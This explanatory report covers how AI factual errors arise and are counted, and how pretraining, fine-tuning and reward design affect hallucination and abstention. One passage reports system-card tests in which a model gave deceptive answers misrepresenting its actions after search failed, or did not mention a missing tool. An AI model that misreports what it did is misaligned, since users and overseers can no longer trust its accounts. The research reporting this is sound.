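# Where to fix factual errors in AI systems: model training, retrieval or checking afterwards

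## How factual errors arise in an AI system and how they are counted

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Its developer first trains it on a very large body of text (pretraining), then adjusts it with smaller sets of examples (fine-tuning) and with rewards for good answers (reinforcement learning). Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini combine such a model with a chat window, a search tool and other software.

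Most of what AI assistants state about the world is true, but the wording usually doesn't show which statements are false. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that, on a sample of real ChatGPT queries, grader models found no error in 93.9% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers with search and in 88.0% without it. Companies can work on the remaining errors in several places, or layers: pretraining, fine-tuning, retrieval (finding documents for the model to answer from), self-checking by the model, and external verification of the answer.

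### One question, step by step

Suppose an engineer asks an AI assistant for the higher heating value of coal coke made from bituminous coal, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) use this question in *AA-Omniscience* to show how they grade models on factual recall. A software firm, the deployer, built the assistant on a model from another company, the developer.

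The model first produces a candidate answer from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Its parametric knowledge is what it can state from those weights alone, without documents or search. The figure for coke may be missing from the weights or garbled because the training text rarely contained it or had it wrong. A model would make some errors even if its training text had none, according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). The developer trains the model, and the deployer mostly uses the weights unchanged.

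The model then either answers at once or searches, and the typical error is to answer from weak parametric knowledge when a search tool is available. Jackson and colleagues note that poorly calibrated models, whose confidence is a bad guide to their accuracy, call tools needlessly and fail to call them when they would help. Weak knowledge also makes searches worse, since a model has to interpret the acronyms in a question before it can write a sensible query. The deployer decides whether the model has a search tool, and the developer's training affects how often the model uses it. OpenAI controls both in ChatGPT, and its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that picks a faster or a slower model partly by whether the question needs tools.

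A search can return the wrong document, such as a table for petroleum coke or an old edition, or it can return nothing. A search company usually runs searches of the open web, and the deployer runs searches of its own files. When a search fails, the model may answer as if it had worked. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test of GPT-5.2 Thinking on questions that require browsing, in which every browsing call returned an error. The model gave deceptive answers, meaning answers that misrepresented its reasoning or actions, in 9.1% of cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar test with the search tool switched off. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool about ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

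The model then drafts an answer from the documents and its weights. It can read the wrong row, make a mistake in a unit conversion, or fill a gap in the documents from memory. It can also give a number when it should give none. How often it does this depends on the deployer's instructions as well as the developer's model, and strict format requirements may lead to more guesses. OpenAI asked models questions about scientific charts with the charts removed and counted how often they answered anyway. GPT-5.2 Thinking did so 54% of the time under lenient format requirements and 88.8% of the time under strict ones, such as an instruction to output only an integer. Its predecessor, GPT-5.1 Thinking, did so about 34% of the time under both.

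Some products pass the draft answer to a verifier, a separate program or model that checks its claims against evidence. The deployer usually runs the verifier itself or buys it from a supplier. A verifier can miss a false claim or reject a true one. OpenAI gives the same warning about its own factuality figures, because the models that detect the errors also make mistakes.

Last, the deployer's software determines what the user sees. It may cut a caveat, drop a citation or round the figure. Rounding 24.8 to 25 would turn a correct answer into a partially correct one under the grading rules of Jackson and colleagues.

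### False, unsupported and unsure

The engineer sees only a number, and a wrong number looks the same whichever step produced it. The number may be false, or it may lack grounding, meaning support in the document given or cited for it. Either fault can occur without the other. If the retrieved table misprints the value as 28.4 and the assistant repeats it, the answer is grounded but false, and a check against the table would pass it. If the table omits coke and the assistant supplies the true value, 24.8, from its weights, the same check would flag the answer as ungrounded.

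Researchers define "hallucination" in different ways. According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026), the word first described generated text that was unfaithful to a source, and it came to include false claims about the world as language models grew. *Hallucinations in LLMs*, a survey by Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), applies the term to content that is factually incorrect, logically contradictory or fabricated without reliable grounding. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, notes by Horokh and Rizzo (2026) on an MIT lecture, limits the term to false information. A system can therefore improve under one definition without improving under another.

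Citations can introduce two more kinds of error. In a reference failure, the cited source does not exist or the citation describes it incorrectly. In a content-grounding failure, the source does not support the claim, whether or not the source exists. A working link rules out an invented source but not a content-grounding failure.

Answers that express doubt also make errors harder to count. Kim and colleagues want the word "hallucination" kept for confident errors, because an answer like "I am not sure, maybe 25" warns readers that it may be wrong, unlike a bare "25". They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so.

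A confabulation is an arbitrary hallucination, meaning that the model tends to give a different wrong answer when asked the same question again. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives an example. When asked three times for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told to respond only if it knew, an open-source model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong. If a model learned an error from its training text, however, it may give the same wrong answer every time.

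Kim and colleagues define "confabulation" differently. They use it only when a model gets a question wrong, without expressing doubt, under every rewording, instruction and sampling setting they try, even if the wrong answers vary. If some rewording brings out the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, to which people reply "two" although they know the story is about Noah. Under this definition, a wrong answer that the model gives consistently counts as a confabulation, so results about "confabulations" from different papers may concern different errors.

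### When a guess is worth making

Abstention means declining to answer or saying "I don't know" instead of guessing. Whether a model should abstain depends on what a wrong answer costs. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and let a wrong answer lose L points. With a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero only when p exceeds L/(1 + L).

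| Cost of an error (L) | Answer only if p exceeds | Average score for answering at p = 0.6 | Average score for answering at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The top row is an exam marked on accuracy alone, where any guess raises the expected score, even a random birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that such evaluations inadvertently reward unwarranted guessing. At L = 1, where a wrong answer loses one point, the same random birthday loses almost a full point on average. The right L depends on the use, and might be 0 for a pub quiz but 9 or much more for a furnace design.

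The rule only works if the model's estimate of p is accurate. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence should be correct. At L = 3, a model that reports 80% confidence but is right 60% of the time will answer because its estimated gain is 0.2 points, but it will lose 0.6 points on average. Calibration is separate from knowledge. A model with very little parametric knowledge can be well calibrated if its confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* can therefore claim both that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, and that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain.

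An assistant with a search tool can often search instead of guessing or staying silent. If a search would earn v points on average, the confidence needed to answer from memory rises to (L + v)/(1 + L). With L = 1 and v = 0.5, the model should be at least 75% sure before it skips the search, compared with 50% without the tool.

### What a hallucination rate divides by

AA-Omniscience, run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, sets L at 1. The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded those that were too easy, ambiguous or tied to one document's wording. Models get no documents or tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if confident and that abstaining is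 better than being wrong. A grading model classifies each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

Jackson and colleagues compute three figures from those counts. Accuracy is the percentage of questions answered correctly. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so it runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is wrong answers as a share of all responses that were wrong, partially correct or not attempted. It estimates how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not have the right one.

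The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026 and drops questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original. Claude Fable 5.2 leads at its highest setting, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The difference between the two is its share of wrong answers, 12%, or about one question in eight. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of responses that were not correct. That comes to 12/21, or about 57%, though rounding in the published figures allows anything from 51% to 63%.

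Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but it is less accurate than Fable 5.2. The three highest net scores all belong to settings of Fable, and the lowest of the three is 64. Carbon therefore scores 64 or less, which at a 4% hallucination rate means its accuracy is at most about 65%. Suppose it gets 50% right and therefore 2% wrong. If each wrong answer loses one point (L = 1), Fable scores 67 and Carbon 48. At L = 3 they score 43 and 44, and at L = 9 they score −29 and 32. These figures assume that each model behaves as it did under the test's own instructions, but Fable might abstain more if the prompt announced a heavier penalty.

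A low hallucination rate also doesn't show that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis list, at 8%. A program that abstained from every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, and its net score of zero would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original test.

Other tests divide errors by different totals, and the choice of total can reverse a comparison. In *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?*, Zieminski (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 57% accuracy and an 86% hallucination rate on the original questions, and warned that the 86% is not a share of all answers. As a share of all answers, the rate is 37%. The table converts four models' published scores into three error rates. Only the Fable row uses the v1.1 questions, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others.

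| Model | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers graded correct or incorrect | Wrong, of all non-correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (v1.1) | 79% | 12% | 13% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 39% | 86% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 58% | 26% |

GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku look very different in the last column but almost the same in the one before it. Haiku abstains far more often, which is useful, but the answers it does give are wrong about as often as GPT-5's.

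### Errors per claim and errors per answer

All these figures are for questions with one short answer. Real answers usually contain many claims, so the error rate also depends on whether the denominator is claims or answers. The claim-level rate is the share of claims that are false. The response-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one error, or in some tests at least one major error.

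Counting errors per claim and per response can give very different results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be factually correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained a factual error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. The sample consisted of conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, so it overstates how often errors occur in ordinary use.

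A simplified calculation shows how making more claims per answer can offset nearly all of the gain from a lower error rate per claim. If each claim is false with probability e, independently of the others, an answer with n claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. If the older model makes 10 claims per answer and 5% of claims are false, about 40% of its answers contain an error. Reducing the error rate per claim by 23%, which is one reading of OpenAI's figure, brings it to 3.85%. At that rate, about 32% of answers with 10 claims would contain an error. If the newer model makes a quarter more claims per answer (12 or 13), the share falls only from about 40% to about 39%, which matches the 3% improvement that OpenAI reported.

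Treating errors as independent is a crude assumption. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart comparing GPT-5 with earlier models, shows that 12.7% of the model o3's claims were false and 22.0% of its responses had a major error. o3 made roughly nine claims per response, so if errors were independent, about 70% of its responses would contain at least one false claim. Part of the gap between 70% and 22.0% arises because the lower figure counts only major errors. Errors probably also cluster, with one mistaken premise producing several false claims in the same response. For the newer gpt-5-thinking, the two rates were close, at 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of responses.

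Which rate matters depends on what the user does with the answer. An engineer who needs one number cares about the error rate per claim, while a lawyer who files the whole document cares about the rate per response, since one invented case can ruin it. Both rates can fall just because a model makes fewer claims. The same OpenAI chart is more informative than most because it also gives the number of correct claims per response, which was 7.7 for o3 and 7.2 for gpt-5-thinking. The newer model made slightly fewer correct claims per response but nearly two thirds fewer false ones.

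OpenAI's more recent reports, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the GPT-6 Astra card, measure how often a response contains any error and how often the model repeats an error that a user had flagged. Astra improves on both measures, but the reports don't count claims, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from more accurate claims and how much from fewer claims.

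## Pretraining: which facts a model can learn

During pretraining, the developer adjusts a model's weights until it gives high probability to the words that actually come next in the training text. This favors true statements only indirectly, because true sentences are common in that text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives two examples of models that would never state a falsehood: one that answers everything with "I don't know", and one that recites random passages from an error-free corpus. Neither models language well, because neither gives sensible probabilities to new text. A useful model must give some probability to sentences it has never seen, and some of those are false. After the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", a pretrained model gives high probability to dates. If the training text never gave the date, the model spreads that probability over many dates, nearly all of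 them wrong.

### From recognising valid statements to writing them

Kalai and colleagues formalise this intuition by proving that writing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. They divide a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts, V, and errors, E, and assume that the training text contains no errors.

They then set a classification test, "Is it valid?". Half of its items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can take this test. It gives each text a probability, and the rule is to label the text valid if that probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and to label it an error otherwise. Let m be the share of test items that this rule misclassifies, and let err be the probability that a text the model generates is an error. For any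 model,

err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates for each right one. The term δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and their share of the training text.

The factor of 2 comes from comparing how much each misclassification adds to the error rate in the test and in generation. A false text above the threshold makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, at least twice as much. Valid texts below the threshold are also misclassified. Suppose they make up 30% of the training text, and therefore 15% of the test. If δ is near zero, the model also places about 30% of its probability below the threshold. Valid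 texts account for very little of that, at most |V|/|E|, so nearly all of the 30% goes to errors.

The bound can be almost exact. Suppose one person's birthday is missing from the training text, and a model gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule labels every date an error. The rule is right about the false dates but wrong about the true one, which makes up half the test, so m is 1/2. No text has a probability above the threshold, so δ is 0. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, and the actual rate is 364/365. Both round to 99.7%.

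The theorem is informative only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small. If the model gave too much or too little probability to the texts above the threshold, scaling those probabilities by a common factor would improve its predictions, and training should already have made that adjustment. This kind of calibration concerns the probabilities of whole texts. It is weaker than calibration of an assistant's stated confidence, and a model can have one without the other.

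### Facts that appear only once

Spelling follows patterns, so a model can recognise a valid spelling that was not in its training text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if a person is missing from the training text, no method can tell their true birthday from a false one better than chance. The error rate therefore depends on how many such people there are.

The training text can provide an estimate of a calibrated pretrained model's minimum error rate on a type of fact. The estimate uses a method that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. Kalai and colleagues call the corresponding share of training examples the singleton rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts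 wrong.

In their supplement, Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model that remembers every fact it has seen, even once, yet has an error rate close to the singleton rate. All its errors concern people whom the training text left out, and the one-off facts only indicate how many such people there are.

The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, subtracts some corrections from the singleton rate:

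err ≥ singleton rate − 2/(number of wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only 7.7% for a million examples and 18.0% for a hundred million. So 20% is a fair summary only for very large collections, such as pretraining text.

Adding "I don't know" answers to the training text does not eliminate factual errors. A calibrated model reproduces the rate of these answers in the text, which may not match the gaps in its own knowledge. On an unfamiliar question, the model in the supplement says "I don't know" at exactly the training text's rate and otherwise picks an answer at random.

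Models rarely get national capitals wrong. The training text repeats almost all of them many times, so their singleton rate is near zero and the bound allows an error rate of zero. Models became notorious for inventing references to published papers, although few references appear only once. Authors list their papers on web pages and CVs, journals index them and other papers cite them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the errors come from how a neural network represents such facts, since it stores titles less reliably than a database does. They compare this with the errors models make when counting the letters in a word, which arise because models process text in chunks longer than a letter. They did not test this explanation for references. If it is right, repeating references more often would help less than looking them up.

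Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the singleton result on models small enough to control. They trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films, and varied the share of facts that appeared exactly once. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements the models generated rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. The slope is half what the singleton rate alone would suggest, but the theorem also subtracts miscalibration, which rose too.

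They also fine-tuned larger models on synthetic biographies, repeating a small part of the data to make the models overconfident about some facts. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples late in training reduced false statements by about 40%. In two versions of GPT-2, early repetition reduced false statements by 8–10%, but late repetition increased them. GPT-2 is closer in design to today's assistants, so the 8–10% figure is the better guide. The journal lists the reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which match the initials and affiliations of two of the theorem's authors, so this was not a wholly independent check.

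### Whether training could ever remove all errors

A model can escape the bound by abstaining. If the model in the birthday example always answered "I don't know", it would put all its probability on an answer that never appears with that question in the training data. Then δ would be 1, and the bound would fall below zero. Training after pretraining can push a model toward abstaining, so Kalai and colleagues expect a well-aligned model to be poorly calibrated in their sense. In their experiment, even a crude rule of abstaining when two of the model's answers disagree reduced errors.

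Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, draw the much broader conclusion that no language model can avoid hallucination, whatever its design or training data. They treat a model as a computable function from input strings to output strings, and assume that each input has exactly one correct output. Their proof uses a diagonal argument. They list all the models in some class, at every stage of training, as the rows of a table, and all possible inputs as the columns. They then define the correct output for input 1 as something other than model 1's output, the correct output for input 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on, so that every model in the table is wrong at least once. If the correct output for each input also differs from the outputs of all the earlier models in the list, every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

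The proof is valid, but it has little bearing on practice, partly because it defines a hallucination as any output except the single correct one. By that definition, "I don't know" usually counts as a hallucination.

The other reason is that infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*). Suppose half of all questions are one character long, a quarter are two characters long, and so on, and a model fails on every question longer than 30 characters. It fails on infinitely many questions, but fewer than one in 900 million of the questions users ask are that long. Suzuki and colleagues prove that training can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as desired, given a suitable algorithm, enough good data and some prior knowledge of how long the inputs are. They conclude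 that failures in practice come from the data or the algorithm. For arbitrary facts, the singleton rate indicates how far a real collection of text falls short of enough data.

There are good reasons to use retrieval, but the impossibility proof is not one of them. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes from the proof that models need outside help such as retrieval because they cannot fully correct themselves. But a model combined with a search program and a fixed set of documents is also a computable function, so the proof applies to the combination too. The proof gives no error rate for the model alone or for the combination, so it cannot help a company choose between training, retrieval and checking afterwards.

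### Size, rewording and study material

Developers can raise the number of facts a model recalls by making it larger. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters (weights), on 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Each tenfold increase in size added roughly the same number of percentage points to accuracy, and size accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy among the models. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably identify both the subfield of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations and one real piece of their work.

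Across 100 models with known release dates, Li found no detectable improvement in factual recall over time at a given size, although small models had become much better at reasoning. A newer small model may therefore reason as well as an older large one but know fewer obscure facts. Li dropped any question that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right. This removes ambiguous questions, but it also removes some evidence against a link between size and recall, so the 91% may be too high.

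A model's size limits how much it can store, and its training determines how much of that capacity it uses. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on synthetic biographies and measured the stored knowledge in bits (a birthday without the year is about 8.5 bits). Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which by their estimate is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

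Junk text uses up this capacity. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk and presented each useful fact 100 times, the junk reduced the useful knowledge the models stored by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a label, much as a web address marks a Wikipedia page, cut the loss to a factor of 2. The models learned on their own that the label marked useful text. With 1,000 presentations per fact, the loss was only a factor of 1.3, even without labels.

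A model may also store a sentence without being able to use the fact in it. In *Physics of Language Models*, an earlier paper in the same series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people with six attributes each, such as birth date, university and employer. They pretrained a small model on biographies of these people, fine-tuned it on questions about half of them, and tested it on questions about the other half.

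| Biographies in pretraining | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One per person | 9.7% |
| Five per person, reworded, sentences in the same order | 41% |
| One per person, sentences shuffled five ways | 70% |
| Five per person, reworded and shuffled | 96.6% |

With one biography per person, the model could reproduce the text almost perfectly but could not answer questions about it, even with more parameters or more passes through the data. Allen-Zhu and Li examined the model's internal states and found that it had linked a person's employer to all the preceding details together, so the name alone was not enough to retrieve it. When the biographies varied in wording and order, the model linked each attribute to the name. Rewording some people's biographies also improved answers about others whose biographies appeared in only one version. Fine-tuning after pretraining did not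 fix the problem, so Allen-Zhu and Li advise developers to rewrite rare but important text before pretraining, which a small auxiliary model can do.

Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) at Meta took this idea further in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*. In their method, a model reads a document, proposes ways to study it, such as making a timeline or linking a new fact to a familiar one, and then writes new training text in each of those ways. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on the documents behind two sets of questions. One set came from SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, and had answers in Wikipedia. The other, FinanceBench, covers companies' financial filings.

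| Training of the 8B model | SimpleQA, Wikipedia questions | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 7% | 6% |
| Repeating the documents | 16% | 10% |
| Paraphrases | 26% | 18% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 48% | 17% |
| Active Reading | 66% | 25% |
| No extra training, but with the document supplied alongside the question | 66% | 44% |

The synthetic questions covered slightly more of the tested answers than the Active Reading text did, so coverage does not explain Active Reading's advantage. Lin and colleagues attribute it to the greater variety of the Active Reading text.

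The model scored 66% in a favourable setting, where it studied only the documents that held the answers, about 0.1% of Wikipedia. Adding 4 or 16 times as many other articles lowered the score substantially. A higher learning rate and a large share of ordinary pretraining text reversed much of the loss. With those changes, Lin and colleagues trained a model on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of study material covering all of Wikipedia. Its score on the full SimpleQA test rose from 7.3% to 23.5%. A Llama model with 405 billion parameters scored 17.1%, so recall can improve without a larger model. On two tests of more widely known facts, the gains were only 2 to 4 points.

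About a fifth of SimpleQA's questions have no Wikipedia source, which explains part of the gap between 23.5% and 66%. Limited capacity probably explains little of it, since at 2 bits per parameter the model could have stored all of Wikipedia. The scores also don't show how often the models answered wrongly when they could have abstained. One partly trained model had learned enough to give a plausible wrong answer. When asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, it answered Geoffrey Hinton, who won it in a different year.

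### Facts outside the training text

Rewording the training text cannot teach a model a fact that the text lacks. These facts include events after the developer collected the text, and private records such as a company's contracts or a patient's test results. Kalai and colleagues give the example of unpublished birthdays. The singleton bound understates errors on questions about these facts, because it is calculated as if users asked about the same things, in the same proportions, as the training text covers.

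Facts that change are even harder to learn. If a company replaces its chief executive, the old name may appear thousands of times in the training text and the new one not at all. Repetition, which helps a model get capital cities right, then makes it more likely to give the old name.

A deployer could train a model on its own files with a method like Active Reading, but would have to retrain it whenever a price or a contract changed. On FinanceBench, whose questions are about company filings, a model trained on the filings got 25% right, while the model without that training got 44% right when given the relevant filing.

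## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for factual accuracy

After pretraining, a developer can try to train a model to answer more questions correctly, or to abstain when its answer would be wrong. If a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 60 wrong, training that corrects 20 of the wrong answers raises accuracy to 60%. If those 20 answers become "I don't know" instead, accuracy stays at 40%, but the net score (right answers minus wrong ones) rises from −20 to 0. Most of the measured gains at this stage come from abstention.

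In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model questions with written answers and adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Both methods can make factual errors more common.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

People or other models write the answers for fine-tuning, so the answers often contain facts that the model did not learn in pretraining. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured the effect of training on such facts in Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the model each question many times, with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, and labelled a fact unknown if the model never gave the right answer. By this test, 36% of the facts in their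 question set were unknown. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on data with different shares of unknown facts.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about facts it already had. The unknown examples did almost no harm while the model had learned only a few of them, but as it learned the rest, its accuracy on other questions fell. When every training example was unknown, accuracy was 37.5% at the best stopping point and 25.8% after 50 passes through the data. On questions the model had reliably answered before fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Accuracy also fell on types of question absent from the fine-tuning data. For example, learning where places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company.

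Gekhman and colleagues took this spread as a sign that the model had learned to answer without knowing. A follow-up by Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, points to interference between similar names as another cause. They taught a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, invented places paired with real countries. Some names resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. After it learned a million facts about lookalike names, its accuracy on places it had known before fell by 39 percentage points, but with codes it never fell by more than 4 points.

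With 10,000 facts, the loss rose with resemblance, from 2.1 points for pure codes to 10.3 for full lookalikes, with part-coded names in between. If the model had been running out of storage, or had only picked up a habit of guessing, the form of the names should have made little difference. However, Kaplan and colleagues counted only questions that the model used to get right and did not measure whether it also attempted more questions that it should have declined, so fine-tuning may teach a habit of guessing as well.

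Kaplan and colleagues tested two remedies. In ordinary fine-tuning on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. When they updated only the attention layers, the parts of the network that pass information between words, the model learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, and accuracy stayed at 93%. The other remedy, self-distillation, adds a penalty when the model's output probabilities drift from those of an earlier copy of itself. With this penalty, accuracy fell by about 2 points, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as before. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions that contain facts only incidentally, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, self-distillation by 1.7 and attention-only training by 0.9.

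Self-distillation weakens the case against adding facts by fine-tuning, but it does not make fine-tuning a good substitute for pretraining. Kaplan and colleagues tested the new facts with the same questions they had used in training, and Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments showed that a model can reproduce a text and still fail to answer other questions about it.

Developers who do not need to add facts can stop training early or filter out examples with facts the model does not know. They can also choose examples of facts the model knows but recalls unreliably. Gekhman and colleagues got slightly higher accuracy from training only on facts the model sometimes answered correctly (43.6%) than from training only on facts it always answered correctly (40.5%).

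Unknown examples can also be used for training with their answers replaced by "I don't know". *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which fine-tuned models responded to unfamiliar questions the way their training data did. Models trained on confident answers to such questions imitate them, so models trained on abstentions should abstain. Gekhman and colleagues tried this on a training set in which half the examples were unknown. Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, but it answered only 58.7% of all questions. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to 22% and right answers from 43% to 36%.

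### Training only on questions that have answers

Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on maths and programming problems because a program can check the result. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models this way, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition problems. Afterwards the models refused at most 8% of unanswerable maths word problems and at most 16% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. One problem gave the average of a list after someone had erased a number, but left out information needed to identify that number. One of the trained models assumed the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

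*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that Kirichenko and colleagues, using their test AbstentionBench, also found that training for reasoning often makes models worse at abstaining.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, which the model o3-mini wrote by, for example, deleting a key condition or making it vague. Answering "I don't know" to these problems earned a reward of 1. After this training, three of the models refused to answer 79–85% of the unanswerable word problems, but the smallest refused only 4%. Accuracy on solvable maths problems fell by 0 to 10 percentage points, with the largest drops on a set of only 40 competition problems.

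The three larger models also refused 70–99% of the unanswerable factual questions after training only on maths. This is limited evidence of transfer because all the answerable test questions were mathematical, so the test did not measure whether the models might also refuse many factual questions they could have answered. The reward encouraged models to spot defective questions, but not to admit when they could not answer a sound one. On a solvable problem that was too hard for the model, "I don't know" earned 0, the same as a wrong answer.

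### How the reward sets the threshold for guessing

The guessing threshold for exams also applies to training rewards. If a correct answer scores 1 point and abstaining scores 0, the best choice on a question the model has a 30% chance of getting right depends on the penalty for errors. If errors aren't penalised, a guess scores 0.3 on average, so training favours guessing. If an error loses 1 point, a guess scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so training favours abstaining.

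Penalizing errors helps only if a model can avoid the penalty by abstaining. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared a three-way reward (1 for right, 0 for abstaining, −1 for wrong) with a two-way reward that also gave −1 for abstaining. Under the two-way reward, a guess with an expected reward of −0.4 is still better than abstaining, which earns −1.

Two other groups rewarded abstention directly. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, gave 2 points for a right answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, and added points for true statements in the model's reasoning. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a "binary retrieval-augmented reward", which gave 1 point to any response in which a checking program found no contradiction with retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. An abstention contradicts nothing, so it earns 1 point.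 The table shows only the part of each reward that depends on the answer.

| Reward | Right | Abstain | Wrong | Average for guessing at 30% | Answering beats abstaining if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| TruthRL, two-way | 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| TruthRL, three-way | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.4 | 50% |
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | −0.1 | 67% |
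| Binary retrieval-augmented | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | Never |

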